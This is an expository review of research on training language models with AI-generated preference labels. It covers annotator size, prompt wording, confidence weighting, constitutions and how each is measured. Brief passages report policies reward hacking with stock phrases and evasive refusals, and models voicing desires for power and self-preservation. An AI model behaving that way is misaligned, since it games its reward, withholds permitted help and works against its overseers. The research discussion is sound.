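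The Bradley-Terry formula can convert between the scales by dividing the odds. If one policy beats the baseline 71% of the time and the other 68%, then

(0.71 / 0.29) / (0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 1.15,

which corresponds to a preference of 54% in a direct comparison. The same calculation for the two prompts also gives 54%, but the measured value was 59%. A direct comparison of the policies from XS and L might likewise have shown a larger difference than the baseline figures suggest. Lee and colleagues did not report one.

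The study also trained only one policy for each condition. The 59% differs significantly from an even split, but the test only accounts for chance in the ratings. Raters might have preferred one of two policies trained with the same prompt and different random seeds by a similar margin. Checking this would take several training runs per prompt. Lee and colleagues call the study limited and ask for further experiments.

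The reversal doesn't always occur. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) describes a method that orders the training pairs by difficulty, which improved both the reward models and the policies on these three kinds of task. With Llama 3 8B, for example, reward model accuracy on summaries rose from 82% to 89%. This doesn't contradict the reversal, because the method changed the choice and order of pairs, not the annotation prompt. But it shows that accuracy and policy quality can improve together when the gain in accuracy is larger and has a different source.

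### Scoring one summary at a time

Lee and colleagues also tried a direct AI reward, with PaLM 2 XS grading each output from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred this policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time (65% after length correction), compared with 68% (59%) for the policy trained through a reward model on XS's pairwise labels. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they chose the one trained with the direct reward 60% of the time (56% after length correction). On helpfulness, a policy trained with the direct reward beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the annotator and the starting policy were the same model.

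The researchers offer two explanations. The policy gets the annotator's judgement directly, so none of it is lost in a reward model, and that judgement stays up to date as the policy's outputs change. But the prompt also changed. The pairwise prompt presented two summaries, listed detailed criteria and asked for reasoning, whereas the scoring prompt presented one summary and asked for a number from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). An annotator that sees only one summary can't prefer it for its position. Since position had determined XS's choice on 56% of pairs, the new prompt may have helped more than removing the reward model. Training a reward model on XS's scores for the summaries in the original pairs would separate the two effects.

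He and colleagues later tested part of this idea with ten newer annotators, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. They asked each model either to compare two texts or to score them separately, counting the higher-scored text as the preferred one. Scores agreed with human choices more often than comparisons did in all 28 reported combinations of model and task. Some gains were tiny, but GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness rose from 55.6% to 79.1%.

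The test somewhat favours scores over comparisons. For comparisons, He and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the two orders instead of combining both answers into one label, the remedy Lee and colleagues used. Scores also produce ties, and leaving out tied pairs would remove some of the hardest cases.

Better agreement did not reliably lead to better policies. He and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on feedback from Qwen2 72B and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the summaries with those of a reference model. The policy trained on pairwise labels with DPO won 78% of the time. Policies trained on scores won between 66% and 98% of the time, depending on the training algorithm. All the runs with scores used the same annotator and prompt, so the 32-point range comes from the algorithm and its settings. Length may explain part of the difference, since one of the two methods that reached 98% produced summaries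 averaging 409 characters, compared with 162 for a method that won 80%.

### Labelling throughout training makes size matter more

Annotator size had a small effect in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but this result did not hold when the training method changed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used the same summarisation task, the same three sizes of PaLM 2 and the detailed prompt without reasoning, and again trained an XS policy. But they had the annotator compare two new outputs from the policy at every training step, and used DPO to train on its answers without a reward model. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged the results.

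| Opponent | XS as annotator | S as annotator | L as annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Policy trained on human labels with a reward model | 50% | 64% | 87% |
| Policy trained on AI labels with a reward model | 41% | 52% | 82% |

By the Bradley-Terry calculation, the win rates against the baseline imply that the policy trained with L would beat the one trained with XS about 81% of the time, compared with 54% for Lee and colleagues' policies. Human raters, like Gemini Pro, rated the policy trained with L higher. They gave it a quality score of 3.95 out of 5 in the team's main evaluation, while the policy trained with XS scored 3.41.

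One likely reason is that a fixed reward model limits how much a good annotator can help. Guo and colleagues trained another policy with DPO on fresh outputs, using labels from the reward model instead of from L. This policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained directly on L's labels. As the policy improves, its two outputs also become harder to tell apart, and a weak annotator has more trouble with close pairs.

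The treatment of uncertain labels may matter too. Guo and colleagues used a form of DPO that needs a winner and a loser for every pair, so an average probability of 0.51 has the same effect on training as one of 0.99. Under Lee and colleagues' soft labels, a pair at 0.51 would hardly have counted. In the earlier study, XS chose the same position in both orders on more than half of the pairs, so its averages were probably often close to 0.5. Neither team compared soft and hard labels with a small annotator.

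Guo and colleagues also used the prompt to control the length of chatbot replies. They trained three policies with the same annotator, L, asking it to prefer helpful replies for one policy, "helpful and short" replies for another, and "helpful and very short" replies for the third.

| Instruction to the annotator | Average length | Quality score from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
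| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

Even the shortest replies scored slightly higher than the baseline's 3.19. A few words of instruction cut the length by two thirds, a much clearer effect than that of any prompt in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Those prompts all asked for a good summary or reply, in more or less detail, while the new instructions changed what counted as good. The shorter replies also scored lower for quality than the longer ones, though raters who tend to prefer longer replies may have exaggerated the difference.

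These win rates all depend on the baseline. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that chatbots gained from AI feedback mainly when the annotator was stronger than the model that had written their earlier training examples. Training them directly on the stronger model's answers worked as well or better. Lee and colleagues trained their baseline for summaries on Reddit summaries, and raters preferred the outputs of the policy trained on AI labels to those reference summaries 79% of the time. Because the baseline was so weak, even XS's labels could bring a large improvement. A baseline trained on summaries written by PaLM 2 L would have left less room for improvement and might have made the difference between the annotators clearer.

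## Chat models trained on labels from weak and strong annotators

Annotator size made a large difference when PaLM 2 labelled fresh summaries throughout training, but some experiments with chat models found almost no effect. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used annotators with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters and got policies of nearly equal quality. The smallest annotator did better than GPT-4. All three had an advantage over PaLM 2 and GPT-4 because Tao and Li first trained them on human labels from the same dataset.

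### Small annotators fitted to human labels

An off-the-shelf annotator takes its criteria from the annotation prompt and its general training, whereas a fitted annotator learns them from examples of human choices and needs no prompt. Tao and Li split Anthropic's dialogue data, which Lee and colleagues had also used, into two parts. They fitted an annotator to the human labels in one part, then replaced the human labels in the other part with the annotator's.

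The annotator first learns to imitate the responses that people preferred, and then trains on the pairs with DPO. It scores a response by how much DPO has changed its probability:

score = β ln(probability after DPO / probability before DPO).

The response with the higher score is labeled as preferred. The policy then goes through the same two stages, with the annotator's labels in place of human ones. A separate reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, then grades the policy's answers to new requests.

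The policy in the size comparison was OPT-1.3B, an open model that Meta released in 2022. The fitted annotators were OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 instead followed a prompt suggested by Lee and colleagues, so its loss to OPT-125M is better evidence of the effect of fitting than of the effect of size.

Random variation could hide a moderate effect of annotator size. The policy trained on OPT-125M's labels received an average grade of 4.84, while policies trained on labels from two other fitted annotators of about the same size received 4.55 and 4.87. The policy trained on human labels received 4.63. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-125M experiment with five other random splits of the data, the grades had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35.

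The labels themselves also improve only slowly as the annotator gets larger. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) fitted four sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured each model's agreement with human labels, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries.

| Size of fitted annotator | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
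| Label agreement | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

A model 14 times as large gained 3.2 points, while OPT-125M gained 4.4 points when the researchers fitted it to 30% of the dataset instead of 10%. With 30%, it agreed with people on 65% of helpfulness pairs and 67% of harmlessness pairs. PaLM 2 L, with its base prompt, reached 68% and 69% on a different selection of pairs from the same source.

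A fitted annotator has an easier task than an off-the-shelf one because it only has to learn what one group of raters liked, and their disagreements limit its accuracy however large it is. It also scores each response separately, so it can't have a position bias. An off-the-shelf annotator has to understand the prompt and usually has to compare two texts without being misled by their order. A better prompt can help. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports high-quality feedback from Llama 2 13B Chat when the model first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference.

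### Errors on close pairs do less damage

The labels from OPT-125M matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out how much the other 39.4% mattered, Tao and Li trained one policy on only the labels that matched and another on only those that disagreed. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with human labels after flipping 39.4% of them at random. The table shows the policies' average grades.

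| Labels used for training | Errors made by OPT-125M | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human ones | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels contrary to the human ones | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Removing the random errors raised the grade by 0.66, but removing OPT-125M's errors did not raise it. Even the policy trained only on OPT-125M's contrary labels did much better than the untrained model, which scored about 2.2. Imitation could explain this improvement, because the policy also learned to imitate the responses OPT-125M chose, and many of these were good. Tao and Li don't report the grade after imitation alone, so it isn't clear whether the contrary preferences contributed anything.

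The two kinds of error fall on different pairs. According to the reward model, the response that OPT-125M chose was better by 2.27 points on average when it matched the human choice, and worse by only 0.36 when it didn't. The average advantage of the chosen response over all pairs is therefore

0.606 × 2.27 − 0.394 × 0.36 ≈ 1.23.

With human labels, the second term is added instead of subtracted, which gives 1.52. Random flips affect clear and close pairs alike, so they reduce this to 1.52 × (1 − 2 × 0.394), or about 0.32. Both sets of flawed labels agree with people equally often, but the average advantage is almost four times as large with OPT-125M's errors as with random flips.

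A larger annotator might not have done much better on the pairs where OPT-125M and the human raters disagreed. Tao and Li took 100 of these pairs and 100 where the two agreed, and asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which response was better. Its most frequent answer made up 84% of the ten on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed ones. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up about 62% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on many of the disputed pairs.

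But some disputed pairs were not close. In one, a user asked which vegetables were healthiest. The human rater chose a reply that only asked what the user meant, while OPT-125M chose one that listed kale, broccoli and other vegetables. The reward model scored the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. Its scores agreed with OPT-125M's choice on 44.3% of all disputed pairs. An annotator that reproduced the human labels perfectly would raise the average advantage only from 1.23 to 1.52, but one that corrected human mistakes could raise it further.

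### Weighting each label by the annotator's confidence

If most errors occur on pairs with similar scores, a developer can reduce the damage by giving those pairs less weight. Afzali and colleagues replace the last layer of a small language model with a single output that scores a response. They train this model with the Bradley-Terry loss on human labels for 30% of the dataset, then use it to label the other 70%. Their annotator is therefore a small reward model, though the policy learns from its labels through DPO.

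If P is the probability that the annotator assigns to its preferred response, the weight of the pair is

C = 2P − 1.

DPO multiplies each pair's loss by C. A pair with P = 0.5 has no influence, one with P = 0.75 has a weight of 0.5, and one with P = 0.95 has a weight of 0.9.

This resembles a soft label but has a different end point. Let Q be the probability of the same preference that the policy implies at some stage of training. The force with which each kind of label pushes the policy towards the preferred response is

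soft label: P − Q

weighted hard label: (2P − 1)(1 − Q).

At the start of DPO, Q is 0.5 for every pair, and both expressions equal P − 0.5. Training on a soft label stops moving Q when it reaches P, but training on a weighted hard label keeps moving Q towards certainty. Weighting therefore determines which pairs dominate training but doesn't limit how strongly the policy learns to prefer one response.

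Afzali and colleagues arrived at this method after trying a simpler one that kept only the highest-confidence pairs. They tested it on datasets for helpfulness, harmlessness and both combined. The table shows how often another reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the same model's answer before DPO, averaged over the three datasets.

| Labels used for training | OPT-125M labels, OPT-1.3B policy | Qwen2.5 0.5B labels, Qwen2.5 7B policy |
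|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All AI labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

The best cut-off differs between datasets, and a developer can't know it in advance. Weighting needs no cut-off and did better than selection, with averages of 71.8% and 72.7% on the same datasets.

In the main comparison, which covers two larger policies, three datasets and three training objectives, weighted labels averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for human labels and 65.7% for Tao and Li's method. Weighted labels beat each by a little over three points, or about 5% in relative terms.

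Afzali and colleagues also fitted the annotator differently from Tao and Li, so their gain over Tao and Li's method doesn't come from weighting alone. Their annotators agreed with people on 64.8% of pairs on average, compared with 54.9% for annotators fitted in Tao and Li's way. A more informative test kept the same annotator and changed the weights. Using P itself as the weight, so that even a pure guess keeps a weight of 0.5, lowered the average from 72.7% to 69.4%.

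The claim that weighted AI labels beat human ones is less well supported. Each result comes from a single training run, and the figures for human labels are inconsistent. On the combined dialogue dataset, OPT-1.3B scored 64.4% with human labels in one comparison and 71.5% in another. It scored 69.9% with weighted AI labels. Afzali and colleagues also report that weighted labels based on 20% of the human annotations outperformed the full set of human annotations, but only by 70.3% to 69.7%.

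The annotator can also be confident and wrong. In a conversation about avoiding taxes, it preferred the reply "You can download it from your browser" and gave the pair a weight of 0.9999, but the human rater had chosen the other reply. Weighting increases the influence of errors like this, so it helps only if confident labels are usually right.

When an annotator is fitted to human labels, the choice of labels does much of what the annotation prompt would otherwise do. Afzali and colleagues varied the mix of human labels used to fit the annotator and trained the policy on the same pairs each time.

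| Labels used to fit the annotator | Policy's result on harmlessness | Policy's result on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Half of each | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| 20% harmlessness, 80% helpfulness | 56.1% | 67.1% |

These differences are larger than the effect of changing the annotator. On the combined dialogue data, Qwen2.5 14B as the policy reached 79.7% with labels from OPT-125M and 80.6% with labels from Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is newer and four times larger. OPT-13B as the policy reached 61.3% and 62.5% with the same two annotators.

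### The quality gap within a pair

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, replaced the annotator with a rule that doesn't depend on the responses' content. They modified Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models in which models with up to 72 billion parameters answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answer the same prompts, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. They then used DPO to train the same 8B policy as the original recipe.

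| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Policy before DPO | 57.2 |
| Policy trained on original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Policy trained on Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The policy performed much better than both models that wrote its training data. Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, which gives the policy a direction in which to improve. Imitation can't explain the gain, because the model that wrote the preferred answers was only about as good as the policy was before this training.

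They demonstrated this with the number of bold headings, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and 4.4 after it was trained to imitate answers with three. But when it was trained with DPO to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The policy can go far beyond anything in its training data, which is useful if the preferred answers are consistently better but harmful if they only differ consistently in something like length. An annotator with a slight but consistent preference for headings could produce the same labels as those used in this experiment.

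Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, which directly tests the effect of the annotator. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, so almost a fifth of the labels changed, but the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9, only slightly below the 63.4 of the policy trained on the size rule's labels. Some individual scores differed more. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (62.4 instead of 57.7), and lower on a set of difficult maths problems (40.6 instead of 42.6).

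To vary the gap, the researchers formed all 21 pairs from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each gap by having GPT-4o grade 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Improving the preferred responses also helped little once they were about as good as the policy's own.

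The gap explains only part of the results. Pairing responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than before training. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs. Both were much better than what the policy normally wrote, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy unlearned good behaviour. A wider gap probably also makes the size rule right more often, so the 21 datasets don't separate the benefit of clearer differences from the benefit of more accurate labels.

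The size rule works because the developer has chosen two models of different quality and knows which one wrote each response. A strong annotator adds little in this case. If both responses come from the same model, the developer has no such clue, and all the information in the label has to come from the annotator.

### The policy's starting point

How much a policy can gain from any labels depends on how good it already is. This probably explains why Sharma and colleagues saw gains mainly when the annotator was stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations, which are the example answers a policy imitates before preference training. They used 10% of their prompts for imitation and the rest for DPO, where each pair had one answer from the demonstration model and one from the policy.

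When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise a policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. When the annotator also wrote the demonstrations, the gain almost disappeared. Yet the test should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the labels and judged the results.

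These experiments varied the demonstrations but never used a weak annotator. They therefore show that a policy needs room for improvement, but not that the annotator has to be stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations. Tao and Li's annotator, OPT-125M, was far weaker than the policies it helped to train, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Even a perfect annotator can't make up for a poor set of answers. Sharma and colleagues simulated a task with 100 possible answers, ranked by their true reward. The demonstration model's answers were mostly around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Training the policy on 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers improved it, but imitating the demonstrations gave a better result because the pairs contained too few good answers.

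In another test, the researchers swapped the training pairs of two policies. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% after training on its own answers and 68.5% after training on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The choice of policy changed the win rate by more than 20 points, while the source of the answers changed it by less than three.

Geng and colleagues give a mathematical reason why better policies may gain less, using a simple classifier instead of a language model. They represent each model as a direction and measure its quality by a, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. The policy learns to prefer the answers of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. It can improve if

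(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) − a₀s > 0.

Here a₁ is the stronger teacher's quality, a₂ is the weaker teacher's, and a₀ is the policy's. The term s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the policy's errors.

For a policy with 67% accuracy, a₀ is 0.5 and the gap between the teachers is multiplied by 0.75. At 86% accuracy, a₀ is 0.9 and that factor falls to 0.19, while the factor on shared errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The same pair of teachers therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, and any errors that reinforce the policy's own do more harm. Such an overlap is rare in this model if the direction has many dimensions and the errors are unrelated, but language models trained on similar text may well share more of their errors.

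### When the policy writes both answers

Annotator size mattered most in Guo and colleagues' experiment. There, the policy wrote both outputs in every pair, so a rule based on which model wrote each output could not have replaced the annotator. A fitted annotator has another problem when it labels new outputs throughout training. Afzali and colleagues had their fitted Qwen2.5 0.5B label new answers from a 3B policy and compared it with a publicly available reward model of about the same size.

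| Source of labels during training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model, 0.5B | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Fitted annotator, weighted labels | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Fitted annotator, Tao and Li's method | 56.3% | 44.1% |

On summaries, the fitted annotators left the policy worse than before DPO by this measure. Size can't explain the difference of about 30 points on dialogue. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to having fitted the annotator only to the dataset's older responses, which differ from those the policy writes during training. A larger fitted annotator might generalize better to unfamiliar responses, but they didn't test one here. So far, the evidence that a tiny annotator is good enough applies mainly to a fixed set of pairs similar to those the annotator was fitted to.

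### How the measure of success can hide the annotator's effect

Afzali and colleagues compare each trained policy with the same model before DPO. As in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a weak baseline may have made the labels look better than they were. In one example, the baseline answered a request to summarise a Reddit post with "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content." The trained policy wrote a summary of about 100 words for a post of about 120. The reward model scored the baseline's output at −3.4 and the trained policy's at 4.8. Larger policies start from a better baseline, which may be why OPT-13B trained on human labels reached only 56.9% on dialogue, compared with 71.5% for OPT-1.3B.

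Tao and Li compared policies directly, with GPT-4 as the judge, and policies trained on OPT-125M's labels won about half the time against policies trained on human labels. The comparison used only 100 prompts, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The reward model behind their other results may also favor the same responses as annotators fitted to human choices, which would put GPT-4 at a disadvantage as an annotator.

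The 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues use mostly test knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. An annotator could change a chatbot's tone or level of detail without affecting these scores much. The researchers describe the size rule's results as comparable to those from GPT-4o's labels, except on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares whole answers. Having people compare policies trained on a small and a large annotator's labels would be a better test of differences in tone or detail, but none of these four studies does this.

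## Written principles as annotation prompts

A fitted annotator learns what to prefer from human labels, whereas a constitution is a written list of principles for judging answers. When an annotator reads one of these principles before comparing two responses, that principle is part of the annotation prompt. Researchers can rewrite it to see how the prompt affects the reward, but they need to know whether they changed its meaning or only its wording. Most of the experiments below change both.

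### Sixteen principles for one goal

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. They had a helpful model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a new model to imitate the rewrites. The new model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and an annotator compared each pair.

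For each comparison, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. They gave the annotator the conversation, the principle and the two responses, and had it complete the line "The answer is:". They used its probabilities for the two options as a soft label. Each principle produced about 11,400 labels. The researchers trained the reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

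The principles overlap, but their criteria for the better response differ. One criterion is which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, another is which is more family-friendly, and another is which sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi.

Bai and colleagues report that the reward model was notably more robust with 16 principles than with one principle for all labels, but they give no figures. Their only chart on the number of principles covers the earlier stage, in which the model rewrote its own answers. Using more principles didn't make those rewrites less harmful, though the researchers expected it to make them more varied.

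The researchers also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Policies that trained for too long had become harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative requests, which is a form of reward hacking. In the published list, three of the 16 principles warn against preachy, accusatory or condescending responses. Each comparison used only one principle, so these warnings applied to about 19% of the labels.

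Human raters found the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels, but the two sets of labels came from different instructions. The people who supplied the older labels had simply chosen the less harmful answer, which was often evasive. The instructions for the final test favoured answers that explained a refusal. Some of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from newer criteria, not from replacing people with a model.

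### Reasoning made the labels overconfident

In another version, the annotator reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually stated which response was better in its reasoning, so the probability it then gave each response was close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more.

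Lowering a label from 0.99 to 0.6 cuts the target reward gap from 4.60 to 0.41. A close pair and a clear one both end up at 0.6 if the annotator was sure of both, so the limit doesn't recover the annotator's lost uncertainty. On average, limiting fully confident labels to 0.6 has the same effect as flipping 40% of them at random. The limit may have helped because the same reward model also learned from human labels for helpfulness, which had more influence once the gaps for harmlessness were smaller.

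When the annotator did not reason first, its probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well, and soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The policy trained with reasoning and limited labels was slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful. Asking the annotator to reason changed its labels enough to need a correction, even though the request added no criteria.

Bai and colleagues tested label accuracy on 438 comparisons they had written themselves. Larger annotators were more accurate, and reasoning clearly improved the larger ones. They expected from this trend that annotators with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Averaging five sampled rationales improved accuracy slightly more, whereas Lee and colleagues found that averaging made PaLM 2's labels worse. The test covered only the labels, so it doesn't show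 how much a larger annotator would have improved the policy.

### One broad principle or a list of specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether the idea of doing what is best for humanity could replace a detailed list of principles. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on a personal identity. The broad constitution worded its one idea in nine ways, for example by asking which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

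In the cleanest comparison, the same 175-billion-parameter annotator labelled the same pairs of responses with each constitution, and a reward model of the same size learned from each set of labels. The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless and a risky answer. One question for the chatbot is whether it would claim that it ought to shape the world to serve its goals.

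The specific principles did slightly better on average. On some traits the broad principle nearly matched them, but on self-identity it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's claims about its identity are less obviously connected to the good of humanity. A broad principle works only if the annotator makes such connections itself. They regard this reliance on the annotator as a potentially huge problem, because its idea of what is good for humanity depends on its training data and probably varies with language and culture.

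The broad principle did better on harms that the specific list didn't cover. Its reward model was more accurate on 500 pairs for which four raters had agreed on the less harmful response, and on the 438 comparisons from the earlier paper. When the training data included a wider range of questions, its reward model also identified harmful replies better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

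Kundu and colleagues also trained reward models with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the nine traits jumped between 52 and 175 billion, and the broad constitution seemed to work only at the largest size. The annotator had 175 billion parameters throughout, so these differences reflect the size of the reward model, not the annotator. The researchers also varied the model that wrote the responses. The smallest, with 6.4 billion parameters, led to the best reward models for the specific traits, possibly because its responses were more diverse.

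The evidence from trained policies is less clear. A policy trained with the broad constitution and human labels for helpfulness expressed much less desire for power or survival than an ordinary Constitutional AI policy. Raters found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless. But the two policies' reward models were also trained on different questions and different kinds of labels. The first used hard labels, and the second used labels limited to between 40% and 60%. The researchers didn't train a policy with the specific list, so the controlled comparison of the two constitutions covers only their reward models.

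### Positive and negative framing

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of single principles. They collected 185 principles from AI constitutions, public surveys and psychology, and rewrote them all to begin "Choose the response that". Llama 3 8B then applied each principle to 1,800 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. It agreed with people on 57.8% of the pairs on average, ranging from 51.1% to 62.5% depending on the principle.

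Positively framed principles, which describe what a response should contain, matched people's judgments more often than negatively framed ones. The odds of a match were 27% higher, which the paper wrongly describes as 27% more likely. For instance, if negative principles matched 55% of the time, positive ones would match about 61% of the time. Principles about traits, such as being reliable, did slightly worse than principles about actions.

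Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate framing with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but they didn't write every principle both ways. Instead, two of the researchers labeled the existing principles as positive or negative, and the two groups often differ in content as well as wording. Judgments based on a negative principle about caution with medical advice matched human preferences only 51.3% of the time, presumably because few of the conversations involved medicine. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of negative wording from that of narrow or irrelevant content.

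The annotator also has to decide what to do when a principle doesn't apply. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses two prompts for applying a constitution. One lets the annotator rely on what it has learned about human preferences where the constitution has gaps, and the other discourages this. Given the same irrelevant principle, an annotator could produce sensible labels with the first prompt and nearly random ones with the second.

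Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They trained one on labels based on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, and the other on labels based on 15 that they had selected for being distinct and statistically stable. Llama 3 8B then judged whether each policy's answers or the original model's better fitted each principle.

Framing now had the opposite effect. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle policy did best were negatively framed, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positively framed. Kyrychenko and colleagues suspect that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract aims. But the training conversations all came from a dataset about harmful requests, which may have made the policy more cautious. A cautious policy would do well on principles against aggression and badly on principles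 about friendliness, however they were worded. The policy won only 45.5% of all comparisons, so by this measure it followed its constitution slightly less well than before training.

Results on standard benchmarks were better. In the table, higher scores are better except for unnecessary refusals.

| Benchmark | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting tricks to bypass safety rules | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
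| Handling requests for misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Unnecessary refusals | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Training with a quarter of the principles gave about the same overall result as training with all of them, with a clear gain on one test. This comparison measures how changing the constitution affects the trained policy, but with only one policy per constitution, some of that gain may be chance. Dropping 43 principles also changes what the labels reward, so the comparison tests the constitution's content as well as its length.

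### More detailed principles

Detailed instructions can help if they replace the annotator's guesses. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticise a simulated doctor's conversations with patients under four sets of instructions. The doctor, played by the same model, then tried again with the feedback in its prompt. The study used no reward model or further training.

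The 215 human raters preferred the most detailed constitution in three areas: building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions, and responding to emotions. It made no clear difference to gathering or giving information, although it had whole sections on both. It did worse than no constitution at helping patients manage their treatment. A constitution that only mentioned a doctor had no detectable effect.

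Redgate and colleagues took the detailed constitution from the same framework as the raters' questions, so it may have done well because it matched those questions. They also produced only two conversations per constitution. With 215 raters, they could tell fairly reliably which of these conversations people liked, but two other conversations from the same constitution might have been rated higher or lower.

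*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger effect on labels. Detailed definitions for each category, combined with panels of several models, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Most remaining disagreements came from cases where several provisions applied at once. The figure is for both changes combined, and it measures consistency, which can be high even when a definition is wrong because annotators that follow it closely will agree on the wrong label.

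### Labels from five moral theories

Asking for a different kind of ethics changes the prompt's meaning more. *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare written justifications of moral choices. The annotator judged which justification was more persuasive and closer to one of five approaches: commonsense morality, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, deontology (an ethics of duties) or justice. Each approach had its own 410-million-parameter reward model and its own policy.

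The researchers tested the reward models on pairs in which they counted Gemini's justification as better than Llama 2's. The table also shows how often the policies' moral choices matched human labels before reinforcement learning, after imitation training, and after training on the reward model.

| Approach | Reward model favours Gemini | Original policy | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
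|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 85.7% | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 28.9% | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.1% | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% |
| Deontology | 69.4% | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
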